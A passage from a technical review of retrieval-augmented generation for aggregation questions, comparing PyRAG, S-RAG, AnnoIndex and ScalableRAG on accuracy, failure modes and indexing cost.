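Their categories favour that conclusion, because none of the five covers calculation errors. In one example, some models reported growth of 151% instead of 51%. One cause was multiplying the growth factor by 100 without first subtracting 1, which is a wrong choice of operation.

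A second experiment provides better evidence. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 104 of the questions with the documents from all eight fields in one folder. Its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%, although the questions, evidence and calculations were the same. When the documents were in separate folders for each field, it scored 56.7%. The drop therefore came from searching a large, unsorted collection.

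The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-5.5 ran out of time, steps or prompt space on about a quarter of all the questions. With a different agent program, its score on the 104 questions rose from 54.8% to 68.3%.

### Right values, wrong answer

Finding the evidence is the larger problem in these tests, but a model can still get the last step wrong. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes PyRAG, in which a language model writes the search as a Python program. The program calls `retrieve` to fetch passages and `answer` to ask a language model a question about them. It stores each answer in a variable and can use it in the next search.

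With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PyRAG averaged 30.8% on five question sets, compared with 19.0% for a single search and 26.2% for the best alternative that needed no extra training. Shi and colleagues examined 100 of PyRAG's wrong answers on one set and found that missing passages caused about half of them and faulty programs caused about 5%.

The variables make it possible to see exactly where an answer went wrong. In two of the published failures, every retrieved value was right:

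| Question | Stored values | Model's final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | Roth: no; Childers: yes | Neither |
| Are Northwestern University and Middlebury College both private schools? | Northwestern: yes; Middlebury: yes | No |

In the second case, the program had summarised the facts for the model as "Northwestern University is yes, Middlebury College is yes", leaving out the word "private". The model then reasoned that both were public. The Python expression `all(v == "yes" for v in flags.values())` would have combined the stored values correctly without turning them into a sentence.

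PyRAG's instructions require the final answer to come from the language model, but some successful programs in the paper break this rule. One program found how old Virginia Bruce was when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring* by converting the years 1939 and 1910 to numbers and subtracting them to get 29.

Shi and colleagues do not report how often the last step fails on its own, and stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes. But having code count, compare or add the values takes almost no extra work and removes one source of error. S-RAG already leaves the calculation to the database.

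The code needs values in a usable form, though. In another PyRAG failure, the model returned a basketball agent's clients as one piece of text beginning "LeBron James, Dwight Howard". The program looped over the characters instead of the names and made more than 400 useless searches and queries. A count could fail the same way. If the model returned D's actors as the text "A, B, C", Python's `len` would give 7, the number of characters, instead of 3.

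Roig suggests splitting an aggregation question into a separate lookup for each document, and a program could then combine the results. Every lookup would still have to be right, but a prompt with one document should be easier than RIKER's long prompts.

### Building a table or searching for each question

S-RAG has to read the whole collection before it can answer any questions, which takes about 209,000 tokens for the hotel pages and about 39 million for the FinanceBench filings. After that, each question needs only a short query. A system that searches for each question skips this initial reading but has to search and read text again every time.

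If the collection has $T$ tokens and each search reads $s$ tokens, the table becomes cheaper after roughly

$$Q = \frac{T}{s}$$

questions, ignoring the small cost of the queries. With searches that read 20,000 tokens, that would be about 10 questions for the hotels and 2,000 for the filings. The table takes longer to pay off if users keep asking about attributes it lacks, because each new column may require reading every document again.

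Lin's system, AnnoIndex, reduces that cost by adding to its table as people use it. A small language model fills in the first set of columns. When a question needs a new value, the system first narrows down the documents using the existing columns. It then tries simple text patterns, a small model and finally a large model, and saves what it extracts for later questions.

Lin also argues against extracting a knowledge graph instead, saying that graphs are good for exploring relations but cannot aggregate. This is true of systems that retrieve part of a graph and leave the rest of the work to a language model, but a graph query language such as SPARQL can count and average.

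In *ScalableRAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) argue for searching each time. Their agent writes text patterns that divide the documents into named sets, such as hotels with and without a pool. It can combine the sets, extract a number from each document with another pattern, and have a program count or average the results. One version needs no preparation, and another uses a light index. Hasson and colleagues compared both with S-RAG and with A-RAG, an agent that searches for passages and reads them.

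| System | 50 hotel pages | 350 hotel pages |
|---|---|---|
| A-RAG | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 35.5% | 46.6% |
| ScalableRAG, no preparation | 71.7% | 56.0% |
| ScalableRAG, light index | – | 62.4% |

Without the named sets, ScalableRAG's score on the 50 pages fell from 71.7% to 38.4%. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from keeping complete sets that a program can count.

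The program counts exactly what the pattern matches, which may not answer the question. For example, the pattern "swimming pool" would also match a page containing "no swimming pool". ScalableRAG shows the agent samples of the included and excluded text to help it notice such mistakes, but the agent may still miss them.

The comparison with S-RAG also depends on the schema. ScalableRAG's lead over S-RAG with an inferred schema shrank from 36 points on 50 pages to 9 on 350, or 16 with the index, although the two tests used different questions. With the prepared schema, S-RAG scored 89.9% on the 350 pages in its original test. The two studies used different models and judges, but the gap is large enough to suggest that spending a few hours defining the columns can help more than either automatic method.

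There is little evidence on counting over very large collections. ScalableRAG indexed 5 million documents in under 20 minutes and answered questions in 13 to 16 seconds, with a score above 80%, but those questions were ordinary multi-hop lookups, not counts. With a collection that large, the system does not create a set when too many documents match, and prompts the agent to narrow its search. A count with a very large answer could therefore hit a limit again.

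A prepared table makes most sense when the documents are similar and change slowly, and users ask many questions about the same attributes. Searching the documents each time suits mixed collections and unexpected questions. On an AGGBench question about how many papers apply to the legal domain, HippoRAG missed relevant evidence because the structure it had built in advance did not represent that concept.
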